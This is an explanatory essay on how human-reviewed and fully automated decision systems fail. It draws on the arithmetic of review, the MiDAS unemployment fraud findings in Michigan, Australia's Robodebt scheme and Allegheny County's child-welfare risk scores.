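# Decision support and full automation: how each fails, and which failures are gentler

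## Decision support, full automation and what makes a failure gentle

A decision support system gives a person information, a score or a recommendation, and the person decides. A fully automated system decides and acts without a person approving each case. Supervised automation falls between the two. The system acts by itself, but a person watches and is responsible for stepping in when something goes wrong, like a driver minding a car that steers itself. Hospitals, airlines and trading firms use all three, sometimes for the same task.

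Decision support and full automation both fail. People who want a human involved in the decision usually point out that the human can catch the machine's mistakes, while those who want the human out usually answer that humans make plenty of their own. They can both be right about the same system. An arrangement that gets more cases right over a year can still do far more harm on its worst day, so average accuracy is not enough to judge how much damage a failure can do.

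### Four stages, and the point where approval stops

Much of the vocabulary comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. On a hospital ward, an alert that goes off when a patient's readings turn abnormal belongs to the gathering stage. Software that combines the readings with laboratory results and proposes a diagnosis does analysis. If it also recommends a drug and a dose, it helps choose the action, and an infusion pump that delivers the dose without waiting for anyone carries the action out. The degree of automation is how much of these four stages the machine does.

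Each stage can be automated separately. A hospital can fully automate the diagnosis and leave the treatment to a physician, or a physician can make the diagnosis unaided and thereby trigger an automatic treatment. There are also levels of automation within a stage. When choosing an action, software might list several drugs, name one, name one and start it unless a nurse vetoes it, or simply start it. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, a nurse who used to give doses now monitors the pump that gives them.

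The scheme's stages are useful for specifying which part of the work the machine does, but they are a weaker guide to what the person will do next. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to their fellow researcher Kaber, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

Decision support becomes automation when software can act without a clinician authorising each case. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels for clinical AI: informational support, advice, execution that a human confirms, bounded action under delegated authority, and adaptive autonomous management. At the third level, the software prepares orders that are ready to run, and a clinician must authorise each one before it goes out. The fourth level removes that case-by-case authorisation. The first three levels are therefore decision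 support and the last two are automation, which is supervised if somebody has the job of watching and stepping in. Liu and Liu classify a task and an action within a particular workflow rather than a product, so the same program could be support on one ward and automation on the next.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (2026) argues that a formally advisory recommendation may in effect settle the matter when clinicians routinely defer to it or their institution makes it difficult to deviate. This is presumably one reason some regulators apply their rules even when a human approves the decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the federal rules to any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, even when an officer makes the final decision.

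A more exact way to tell real involvement from the empty kind comes from Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, who borrow from computability theory, the mathematics of what a machine can compute. They model the system as a program that sometimes pauses to consult a person, and they ask whether the person's answer can change the output. Their example is a route planner:

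- If it presents one route for the driver to accept or reject, the driver is doing "trivial monitoring", because the only power on offer is to stop the process.
- If it presents several routes and the driver picks one, that is "endpoint action".
- If driver and planner go back and forth over when to travel, where to stop and what to optimise, that is "involved interaction".

Chiodo and colleagues regard trivial monitoring, the power to halt a system, as a crucial safety role despite its name. Halting also requires less skill than correcting an error. Someone who notices that a drug pump is behaving oddly can stop it without being able to work out the right dose.

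### The five measures of a gentle failure

A failure is gentle when each error does little harm, one cause affects few cases, someone notices soon, there is time to stop it, and the damage can be undone. Gentleness does not depend on how often errors occur. One infusion pump might get the dose slightly wrong once in a hundred infusions, which a nurse notices on her rounds and corrects. Another design might almost never be wrong until a software update, after which every pump in the hospital delivers ten times the intended dose on the same night. The second design's failure is not gentle, even though its lifetime error rate may well be lower.

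Those pumps had a common-cause error, in which one fault, such as a wrong rule or a bad sensor, produces the same mistake in many cases. A dose table with a misplaced decimal point produces the same error for every patient on the drug, while pharmacists making separate slips produce scattered errors. Putting a person in the decision does not by itself prevent this, because the faulty table can also feed recommendations, and every clinician who accepts them passes the error on. People can also make common-cause errors without a computer, for example when they learn from the same bad textbook.

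Officials and engineers already grade systems by parts of this list, most often reversibility. The 2024 text of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which sets the safeguards that a federal automation project needs, describes the lowest-impact decisions as "reversible and brief" and the highest as "irreversible and perpetual". The current version also counts the context and the risk attached to the data. *Article 7* of the European Union's AI Act lets the Commission add uses to the Act's list of high-risk systems. One of the criteria, in the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, is how far an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", and an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights can never qualify.

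Military engineering is the better source on the time available to intervene. Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation of the American military's system safety standard, explains how engineers grade software's control over a hazard. Software is "autonomous" if it controls potentially dangerous equipment and no planned, safe intervention is possible before the mishap. It is "semi-autonomous" if independent safety mechanisms have time to act. The semi-autonomous category also includes a display that requires an operator to carry out a set action immediately, where a software fault would let the accident happen. A display with a human operator can therefore be in the same category as a machine that moves by itself. Software that only informs a decision, where avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator's response, ranks two categories lower.

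That grading seems right to a first approximation, because it counts the human as a safeguard only to the extent that the human has time to intervene. Clinical writers reach a similar conclusion by considering irreversibility. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) treats drafting a set of orders for approval and placing an order as different levels of agency, and says oversight is most useful before an irreversible action and least useful as a nominal final review. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (2026) uses severity, irreversibility and time pressure as triggers for a higher level of review.

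### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a machine gives an answer in every case and a person reviews each one. Let e be the machine's error rate. Let c be the catch rate, the share of the machine's wrong answers that the person corrects, and f the false override rate, the share of its right answers that the person replaces with a wrong one. The final error rate is then

e(1−c) + (1−e)f

where e(1−c) is the machine's errors that slip past the reviewer and (1−e)f is the right answers that the reviewer spoils. Subtract this from e and what remains is e·c − (1−e)f. Review therefore lowers the number of errors only when e·c exceeds (1−e)f.

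In a hypothetical example, a reviewer with c = 20% and f = 2% checks 10,000 cases. The machine is wrong 5% of the time on an ordinary day, but a fault raises that to 50% on a bad day.

| | Ordinary day (e = 5%) | Bad day (e = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 500 | 5,000 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 100 | 1,000 |
| Right answers the reviewer spoils | 190 | 100 |
| Errors after review | 590 | 4,100 |

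The same reviewer, with the same skill, lowers accuracy on ordinary days and limits damage on bad ones. On ordinary days the machine gives nineteen right answers for every wrong one, so even a small f can spoil more answers than the reviewer fixes. Rearranging the condition gives a break-even error rate of f/(c+f), about 9% for this reviewer, below which the machine does better alone. Improving on a very good machine is harder still. At e = 1%, 10,000 cases contain 100 errors and 9,900 right answers. A reviewer with f = 2% would spoil 198 of those right answers, so catching all 100 errors would still leave the total worse.

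Review adds 90 errors on each ordinary day and removes 900 on each bad one, so on average it reduces errors only if more than one day in eleven is bad. Most organisations would hope for fewer bad days than that. They might still keep the reviewer, just as people buy insurance that costs more than their expected losses, because 5,000 errors at once could be more than the organisation can repair.

Human review has a second benefit that the error count leaves out. The reviewer overrides the machine 290 times on the ordinary day and 1,100 times on the bad day. Someone who tracks that number would see it nearly quadruple and could look for the fault. So even a reviewer who catches only 20% of errors may be a decent way to detect that something has gone wrong. An organisation without reviewers would need another way to detect it, such as auditing a sample of decisions or tracking complaints from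 the people affected.

The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, had already included the consequences of errors in a related calculation. They compare a human with a machine at detecting failures, using each one's misses and false alarms, the consequences of correct and wrong decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. Accounting for harm can reverse the ordinary-day result above. The reviewer there corrects 100 errors and introduces 190, so review reduces total harm if the average error it removes is more than 1.9 times as harmful as the average error it adds. That would easily be true if review prevented missed overdoses but needlessly delayed painkillers.

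The weak point of this analysis is that c and f vary even for the same reviewer, depending on time, workload and what the reviewer can see. Spending just one minute on each of 10,000 cases takes 167 hours. If the fault is a bad sensor and the reviewer reads the same sensor, c may drop to zero, and the bad day ends with 5,100 errors instead of 4,100. If the fault produces absurd answers, c may rise sharply.

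A reviewer's trust in the machine tends to push c and f in the same direction. A reviewer who accepts everything has c = 0 and f = 0, while a suspicious reviewer catches more errors but also spoils more correct outputs. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it does not flag, despite available evidence against it. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical only partly helps, because scepticism spread evenly over all cases raises f along with c. Reviewers also need information that helps them decide which cases to doubt.

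### What each side has to show

The argument for decision support depends on some premises about the person, and each one is open to a test.

The person must have information that the machine did not receive. A nurse at the bedside, for example, can see how the patient looks. A reviewer who sees only the score and the file used to compute it can add very little, however conscientious they are.

The person must also make mistakes on different cases from the machine. Suppose the machine errs on 500 of 10,000 yes-or-no cases and the person, working alone, errs on 1,000, with the errors independent of each other. Both will be wrong on only about 50 cases, but they will disagree on about 1,400, and somebody has to settle those. Always going with the person's answer gives 1,000 errors, and always going with the machine's gives 500. The total falls below 500 only if someone can tell which of the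 two is right in a given disagreement. When person and machine together do better than either alone, the result is called complementarity. Making different errors allows for complementarity but doesn't guarantee it.

Another factor is time, which supervised automation puts under the most strain. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with the human operator rather than eliminate them, and discussed the classic approach of leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. Under that approach, the operator takes the task back when it is hardest, after a long time without doing it. Experiments tend to show that more automation improves routine work but weakens recovery from a breakdown. Over years, people may also lose their unaided ability by relying on a machine, known as deskilling, which would lower c too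 slowly for anyone to notice.

Finally, the person needs the power to refuse. Chiodo and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Sterz, give four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer understands the system, has the self-control to act on their own judgment, can intervene effectively, and has intentions in line with the purpose of the oversight. They list late notification, fatigue and lack of courage among the ways oversight breaks down. They also warn of the "moral crumple zone", the person who takes the blame for a system's failure while the faulty system stays in use. In that case, the person's involvement makes the failure gentler only for the system's owner.

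Full automation has advantages of its own. A deterministic program gives the same answer to the same case, so its developers can run it on last year's cases before release and know what it would have done. It can act when no person could react in time, and fatigue does not affect its performance over a long night. Automation also removes the reviewer's false overrides, which made up 190 of the 590 errors on an ordinary day in the example above.

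The strongest argument for full automation may be that its errors are easier to repair. Two hundred clerks who have learned a wrong rule need retraining one by one, and some will slip back into it. One correction to a program fixes every copy, and if the program kept records, its operators can find every case the fault affected and decide it again. But copying also spreads the fault before anyone has written the correction. And deciding a case again helps someone who was wrongly refused a payment much more than a patient who has already had the dose.

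## Michigan's unemployment fraud decisions, with and without an investigator

Benefit decisions are easier to study than drug doses because a government can review its past decisions and count how many it reverses. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to find people who had obtained benefits by fraud. The program decided many cases by itself and referred others to an investigator. When the agency later reviewed the fraud findings, it reversed 85% of those the program had made alone and 44% of those involving an investigator.

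Having a person involved probably explains some of that gap. But the two groups of cases differed in other ways, and the agency's staff passed along one of the program's errors thousands of times.

### How MiDAS decided that someone had committed fraud

Under Michigan law, fraud meant an overpayment caused by an intentional misrepresentation. MiDAS could look for overpayments but could not assess intent. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five former claimants, describes in detail how MiDAS worked.

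The program first compared the wages that employers reported each quarter with the benefits the state had paid that quarter. If an employer didn't break the wages down by week, as the agency asked, MiDAS divided the total equally over thirteen weeks, so anyone who lost a job partway through the quarter appeared to have worked through all of it. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* gives the example of Kevin Grifka, who earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before his employer laid him off in February. The agency later claimed that he had made $723.62 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks when he was unemployed.

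A mismatch triggered a questionnaire. It asked whether the person had intentionally provided false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, with a list of answers to choose from. The agency posted it to the person's online benefits account or mailed it to their last address on file. Because the program looked back over six years, many of these people had stopped claiming benefits long before and had little reason to check the account. Those who had opted for email got a message that told them to log in but did not mention fraud. They had ten days to reply, or fourteen by post.

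If a person did not reply, MiDAS recorded that they had knowingly misled the state. It also found fraud when someone replied but chose "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed or certified the claim for them, even if they had denied giving false information on purpose.

The person then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty, with interest at 1% a month. The penalty was four times the overpayment for sums of $500 or more and usually twice for smaller ones. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. If the person did not appeal within thirty days, the program sent a demand for payment and then intercepted tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency garnished wages. At its most automated, MiDAS handled all four stages of the task, from gathering the data to collecting the money.

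### The state decides the cases again

After two partial reviews, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed 62,784 cases in which someone had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). The agency reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%, and WKAR reported refunds of $20.8 million (*Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*, 2017).

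| Review | Who handled the cases | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016, partial | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017, partial | Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, complete | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, complete | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Journalists and scholars tend to repeat the 93% figure, which comes from the 2016 batch. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported on that batch, and the Associated Press (2017) described its cases as handled solely by computer. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the underlying count, 20,965 reversals, and adds that the system had flagged 53,633 cases in all. The 93% therefore covers only part of the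 system's cases, although Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* attaches it to more than 60,000 findings. If the final count of 40,195 includes all 22,427 cases in the 2016 batch, and the earlier reversals stood, about 74% of the remaining computer-decided cases were reversed.

### How much did the investigators help?

The review covered only people who had received a penalty, so it left out flagged cases in which an investigator had cleared the claimant. The 44% is therefore the share of fraud findings confirmed by investigators that the review later overturned. It doesn't measure the share of mistaken flags that investigators caught, and that share can't be calculated from it.

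Suppose investigators had received a random sample of the fraud flags, 85% of them wrong, and had never cleared a guilty person. For 56% of their fraud findings to survive review, they would have had to clear 86% of the wrongly accused, or about 62,000 people. The agency seems unlikely to have done that much investigating. Undark reports that it laid off hundreds of employees who used to investigate fraud claims, and Government Technology quotes a consultant's May 2014 report that two staff members were working on an entire category of older cases.

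More likely, the referred cases were sounder to begin with. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the staff-handled cases as ones that also involved contact with the claimant. If so, people who never replied would mostly have ended up in the group decided by computer. U.S. Department of Labor monitors found that most of the intentional-misrepresentation cases they examined were automatic findings against people who had not returned the questionnaire. The state's reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply, whatever the claimant had done. That policy could explain much of the 85%.

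The distinction between the two groups is also unclear. During litigation the state estimated that only about 14.8% of its fraud findings were potentially "auto-adjudicated", but the 40,195 computer-resolved cases make up 64% of the completed review. Staff could perform any step except generating the questionnaire, and when they decided a case they used the same decision trees as the program. An employee typed the old handwritten answers of Hyon Pak, another plaintiff, into the system, and about four hours later the program closed his cases as fraud, but an employee swore that she had decided them.

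People were much more involved in Michelle Davison's case, but that didn't help her. The agency mailed her questionnaire to an address in Flint where she probably no longer lived. Another letter to that address came back undelivered. In December 2014 she phoned the agency and gave the address of a homeless shelter, but nobody sent the questionnaire again. In January 2015 the agency found that she had committed fraud. A claims examiner swore that he had made the decision on the information he had, and that his manager had approved it. Neither of them seems to have asked whether she had seen the questionnaire. She won on appeal in 2017.

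According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, most of the claimants whose fraud findings it reversed in the final review had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore better at detecting overpayments than an 85% reversal rate suggests. The wrong findings of intent still harmed claimants, because those findings brought the fourfold penalty.

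Finally, the review left out 4,955 cases that had gone through appeals. People with strong evidence may have been more likely to appeal, which would make the remaining cases look better than the full set. The agency did not divide the appeals by who or what had made the original decision, so leaving them out could have widened or narrowed the gap.

Investigators probably prevented some false findings, but the difference between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how many. The figures are stronger evidence that an investigator's involvement was a poor safeguard, since 44% of the findings investigators took part in failed review.

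### The averaging rule, in Michigan and in Australia

The May 2017 review is more useful for understanding why the staff did so badly, because the agency published its reasons. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings that had involved staff, or 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding came from averaging wages over a quarter. Without the wage-averaging reversals, the rate would have been about 13%.

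Some of the claimants the state accused using averaged earnings may really have worked while drawing benefits, but the averages could not show whether they had. The Department of Labor had disallowed averaging, so reviewers threw out any such case unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't.

Review is bad at catching common-cause errors like this one, where the examiner's file contained the same average that caused the program's error. An alert examiner could in principle have spotted the problem, because Khadija Cole's record showed wages of exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014, and few people with irregular work earn the same amount to the cent for thirteen weeks. But the agency's policy was to treat such figures as evidence, so an examiner would have had to doubt the policy as well as the number.

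CSG Government Solutions, which advised the agency on the project, proposed that the system recommend decisions and an examiner review them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. This would have been decision support, but an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the system and not to agree with it. CSG also recommended the averaging, and advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought fraud findings were too punitive, though in hindsight that reluctance looks like a safeguard.

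Another 15% of the May 2017 reversals, affecting roughly a thousand people, happened because the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. An investigator who gathers evidence can correct errors that one who only rereads the file cannot. This may also be why hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, corrected faulty risk scores in child-welfare cases.

Australia's Robodebt scheme repeated the averaging error on a much larger scale from 2015 to 2019. It compared the income that welfare recipients had declared each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. When a recipient did not produce records to explain a difference, the government spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and demanded repayment of any apparent overpayment. In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism,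 neither fair nor legal".

The Royal Commission's account also separates the effect of the rule from the effect of automation. Before the scheme, compliance officers could obtain payslips and other records from employers, and they used averages in limited circumstances. In the scheme's first phase, staff still worked through cases manually but now relied on averages when recipients had not supplied the details. The online system that followed in 2016 made it easy to do this to far more people. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with social security law, so the main fault predated the online system. In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, against some 433,000 people. Removing the staff made the failure bigger, but the debts would still have been unlawful if staff had kept applying the same rule.

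### How gentle was the failure?

MiDAS did badly on harm per error. Brian Russell, an electrician, learned that the state had accused him of fraud when it took $11,000 from his tax refund. He told Undark that he had to declare bankruptcy, go without some of his diabetes treatment and move into a friend's basement. A sheriff's office turned Carmelita Colvin down for a job because of her fraud charge and her debt to the state. A judge dismissed her case in early 2020, nearly six years after the agency charged her. Many other errors did less harm. The agency owed a refund in only 13% of the reversed cases in the May 2017 batch. In the rest, it had often never collected any of the penalty.

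Over the full review period, the state accused 49,910 people of fraud, most of them because of the same matching rules and decision trees. Clerks with a bad rulebook could have made the same errors, but they would have needed much longer to get through that many cases, and some would presumably have balked.

The state took 22 months to switch off the automatic findings, despite many warnings. Kohl notes that the agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million within about a year of the launch. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) describes a backlog of appeals that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. Stephen Geskey, the lawyer who ran the policy unit, testified that he had advised against the decision trees for fraud and that the advice "went unheeded". The phone line could have provided more warnings,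 but about 90% of the 260,000 calls it received in one month of 2014 went unanswered. People eventually caught the failure by noticing the total number of fraud findings. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the director turned off the automatic findings around August 2015 because staff had told her that the system was finding fraud too often.

In principle, there was plenty of time to intervene. A fraud finding took at least ten days and became final only after another thirty. In a 2023 ruling on the same lawsuit, FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a federal appeals court noted that the four remaining plaintiffs lost money only months or years after their notices and had several levels of appeal available in between. It granted two agency supervisors immunity partly for that reason. But the delay could only help people who knew about the findings.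 Kristen Mendyk's notices went to her ex-husband's address, and the state collected $5,983.71 from her between 2014 and 2016. She maintains that she didn't learn of the findings until 2017, though the record shows regular logins to her online account from January 2014. In both Michigan and Australia, the government also left most of the work of stopping an error to the person it had accused.

Automated decisions should have been easier to reverse, and to some extent they were. The agency was able to identify the affected cases and decide them again within two years of turning the feature off. Compensation took longer. *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (Bloomberg Law, 2022) reported that the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in July 2022 that claimants could seek damages. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according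 to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. Carr also lists foreclosures and repossessed cars among the consequences, and repayment years later does not return a lost house. Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency was still garnishing the wages of some people who had missed the deadline to protest.

### Laws that require a person

Michigan changed its law while the reviews were still under way. MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* (2015) summarizes the bill that became Public Act 522 of 2016 as prohibiting penalties based on a "computer identified discrepancy" unless a person at the agency had examined evidence of intent. That person had to assess intent, which MiDAS could not do, rather than just sign off. A later law cut the standard penalty from 400% to 100% of the overpayment, which makes any future error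 less harmful, whether a person or a computer makes it.

*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, describes the settlement of a separate federal lawsuit. The agency agreed to have trained staff review potential fraud and to send findings by post as well as email. It also agreed to obtain wage records that tie earnings to particular weeks, and to delay collection while an appeal is pending. The better wage records probably do more to prevent averaging errors than the staff review does.

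European law restricts automated decisions more generally. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing when these have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. An agency might try to avoid the rule by having a clerk approve every decision. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, ruling that a credit score is itself the decision when a lender relies on it heavily.

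Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding or stopping them, and it mentions automation bias. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", published in the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to public benefits. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and the Act might not cover a system like it, because the preamble excludes programs that only execute rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exclusion.

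### Food assistance in 2026

Michigan now uses AI as decision support in another benefits programme. Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the state's health department has introduced an AI case reader for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food benefit. The tool runs on Google's Vertex AI and flags discrepancies for staff before the state pays out. David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that staff could review only a relatively small number of cases by hand, but the tool could scan every one. A spokeswoman said eligibility staff remain responsible for all decisions.

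That arrangement resembles the one CSG had proposed for MiDAS, and its results depend heavily on how staff respond to a flag. Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents benefits claimants, told Michigan Advance that reviewers will defer to such tools too much unless they know the tools' limits. The state's incentives may also encourage deference. Under a new federal law, the share of SNAP benefits each state pays depends on its payment error rate, and researchers at the Brookings Institution point out that wrongly rejecting an applicant does not count as an error. Michigan's error rate therefore does not rise when an employee follows a mistaken flag and turns away an eligible family, but it might when an employee dismisses a correct flag.

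## Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline when the risk scores were wrong

Michigan's examiners often worked from the same averaged wages as the program, so they repeated its mistakes. At the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the staff had better information than the software. For about two and a half years, a fault in the county's system distorted some of the risk scores they saw. The staff often made the decision that the correct score would have supported, even though they didn't know the score was wrong.

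### From a phone call to a score

When a teacher, a doctor or a neighbour reports a child to the hotline, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate the family. The law requires the county to investigate some reports, such as those of bodily injury or sexual abuse. Many of the others concern possible neglect, and the caller's account may be vague. The county has limited resources, so visiting one family may prevent it from visiting another.

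In August 2016 the county gave its call workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which contains two statistical models built from the county's referrals between 2010 and 2014. One estimates the chance that a child will end up living outside the home, and the other the chance that someone will report the child again. Both use administrative records on the people in the referral, including earlier child-welfare contact, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. The tool converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score that any child in the referral gets from either model.

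If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the referral a "mandatory" investigation. The word is misleading, because the worker can still close the referral if a supervisor approves. But like the approval rule that consultants proposed in Michigan, the label makes closing a referral harder than investigating it.

### The glitch

The tool collected its inputs from the county's databases as each call came in. Some queries wrongly returned zero, so the model could score a family with several earlier referrals as if it had none. Most of the wrong scores were too low. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the problem lasted until February 2019 and that the call workers were unaware of it.

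The county later recalculated the scores with the right inputs, so *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) could compare the score that a worker saw, the score that the worker should have seen and what the worker then did. The glitch had created a natural experiment, in which an accident varies conditions that researchers would otherwise have to vary themselves. Researchers could not ethically send false scores to a child-abuse hotline, and people who handle invented calls in a laboratory may not behave as they would with a real child at risk.

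The study covers 11,802 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017. It leaves out calls that the law required the county to investigate, families already under investigation and referrals without a score.

The workers did pay attention to the tool. After the launch, they still investigated around 45% of cases overall, but their investigation rate for cases with a corrected placement score of 18 or more rose from 58% to 71%.

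### Scores that were too low and scores that were too high

Among cases with a shown score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. If they had relied on the score alone, they would have investigated cases with the same score at the same rate, whether or not the score was right. The investigators' findings largely supported the workers' choices. The county accepted for services more than half of the underestimated cases it investigated in this band, compared with 15% of the others.

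Workers did less well when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all cases shown as mandatory and 57% of those wrongly shown as mandatory, so they were only a little more likely to override the label when it was wrong. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers recognised overestimates.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a re-analysis also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found only 41 referrals with a mistaken label. Workers investigated these referrals more often than comparable ones without a label, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' standard for statistical significance, but together they suggest a slight automation bias. The evidence that workers resisted wrong labels is therefore thin, and much weaker than the evidence that they made up for low scores.

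An unnecessary investigation can be intrusive and frightening for a family, but a missed one may leave a child in danger.

### One referral with and without a call worker

Imagine a school nurse reports a seven-year-old who keeps arriving hungry and in dirty clothes. The family has had four earlier referrals, and an older sister has been in foster care. With the right inputs, the placement score would be 18, but the query returns zeros for the family's history, so the screen shows 13.

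Suppose a fully automated system investigates every referral that scores 16 or more and closes the rest. It closes this one within seconds. Nobody visits, and the parents may never learn of the report. If the nurse calls again a month later, the same query may return the same zeros, and the system will probably close that report too. Nobody can use the mistake to improve the system, because nobody checks on the families whose reports it closes.

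A call worker hears about the hunger and the clothes, then finds the sister in the family's file. The worker can decide that someone should visit without realising that the score is faulty.

| Cases | Share that call workers investigated | Share that a cutoff of 16 would investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Shown score of 11–15, too low | Almost 60% | None |
| Shown score of 11–15, not too low | About 30% | None |
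| All cases shown as mandatory | 66% | All |
| Cases wrongly shown as mandatory | 57% | All |

Of 100 underestimated cases in the 11–15 band, call workers would investigate nearly 60, and the county would accept about 30 for services. The automatic rule would miss all of them. But the call workers would leave about 40 cases uninvestigated, and nobody knows how many of those children needed an investigation.

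A lower cutoff would catch more of the underestimated cases, but it would also send investigators to every correctly scored family in that band. Most of those the county did investigate turned out not to need services.

### What the call worker knew

The call worker had spoken to the person making the report. According to Cheng and Chouldechova, a call takes 25 to 35 minutes on average, including the report to the supervisor, and the score appears only after the worker has entered the referral details. By then the worker has probably formed an opinion about the family.

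The worker could also open the county's records. The fault was in the query that fed the model, so the records were still correct, unlike many of the examiners' files in Michigan.

None of this requires the worker to forecast better than the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to predict such outcomes less accurately than statistical models do. The worker's advantage is in combining the caller's account with the family's records and judging which records matter now. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary of research on the Allegheny tool, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker explained that a prison term from ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". That judgment could be mistaken, since an old conviction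 may still help to predict risk on average. But the worker could consider whether the conviction mattered to this particular report, which the model could not do.

The tool displayed a score without the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have spotted the glitch if they had seen the inputs, because a zero next to "earlier referrals" would look odd for a family with a long case file. But they suggest that workers might also have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped opening the file, which would have made them more likely to miss cases where the score underestimated the risk.

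Many of the call workers had also learned to read the raw records before the tool existed. To see whether this mattered, Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 senior workers, who had each handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the launch, with 16 regular staff who had started after it and 49 temporary staff. The newer workers' decisions followed the score more closely, but the researchers found no evidence that workers' ability to compensate for the glitch depended on experience.

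Access to the call and the records may therefore matter more than experience of doing the job without a score. But the comparison of wrong scores ends in July 2018, less than two years after the launch, and deskilling could easily take longer than that. Senior workers also handled about 41% of the referrals in the wider study, so the comparison can't show whether staff would still be able to catch wrong scores once everyone who had worked without the tool had left.

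### How wrong were the scores?

A "wrong" score in these studies is one that differs from what the same model produces with corrected inputs. The corrected score is still only a forecast, and a high one doesn't always call for an investigation. The county may have visited the family a month earlier, or the caller may have described nothing that counts as neglect. The override figures therefore don't measure how often staff caught a real mistake or overrode a score they should have followed.

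Most of the errors were also small. Fogliato and colleagues report that only 10% of the referrals that should have carried the mandatory label had scores that were off by more than five points. A worker who sees 16 instead of 18 still has reason to worry. The Allegheny evidence is much less informative about a fault that makes all high-risk families look safe.

Both studies are retrospective. The glitch depended partly on the characteristics of the case, so the families whose risk it underestimated may have been at higher risk in ways that even the corrected score missed. Nobody has been able to reproduce the glitch, so researchers cannot calculate how it would have affected referrals from before the launch.

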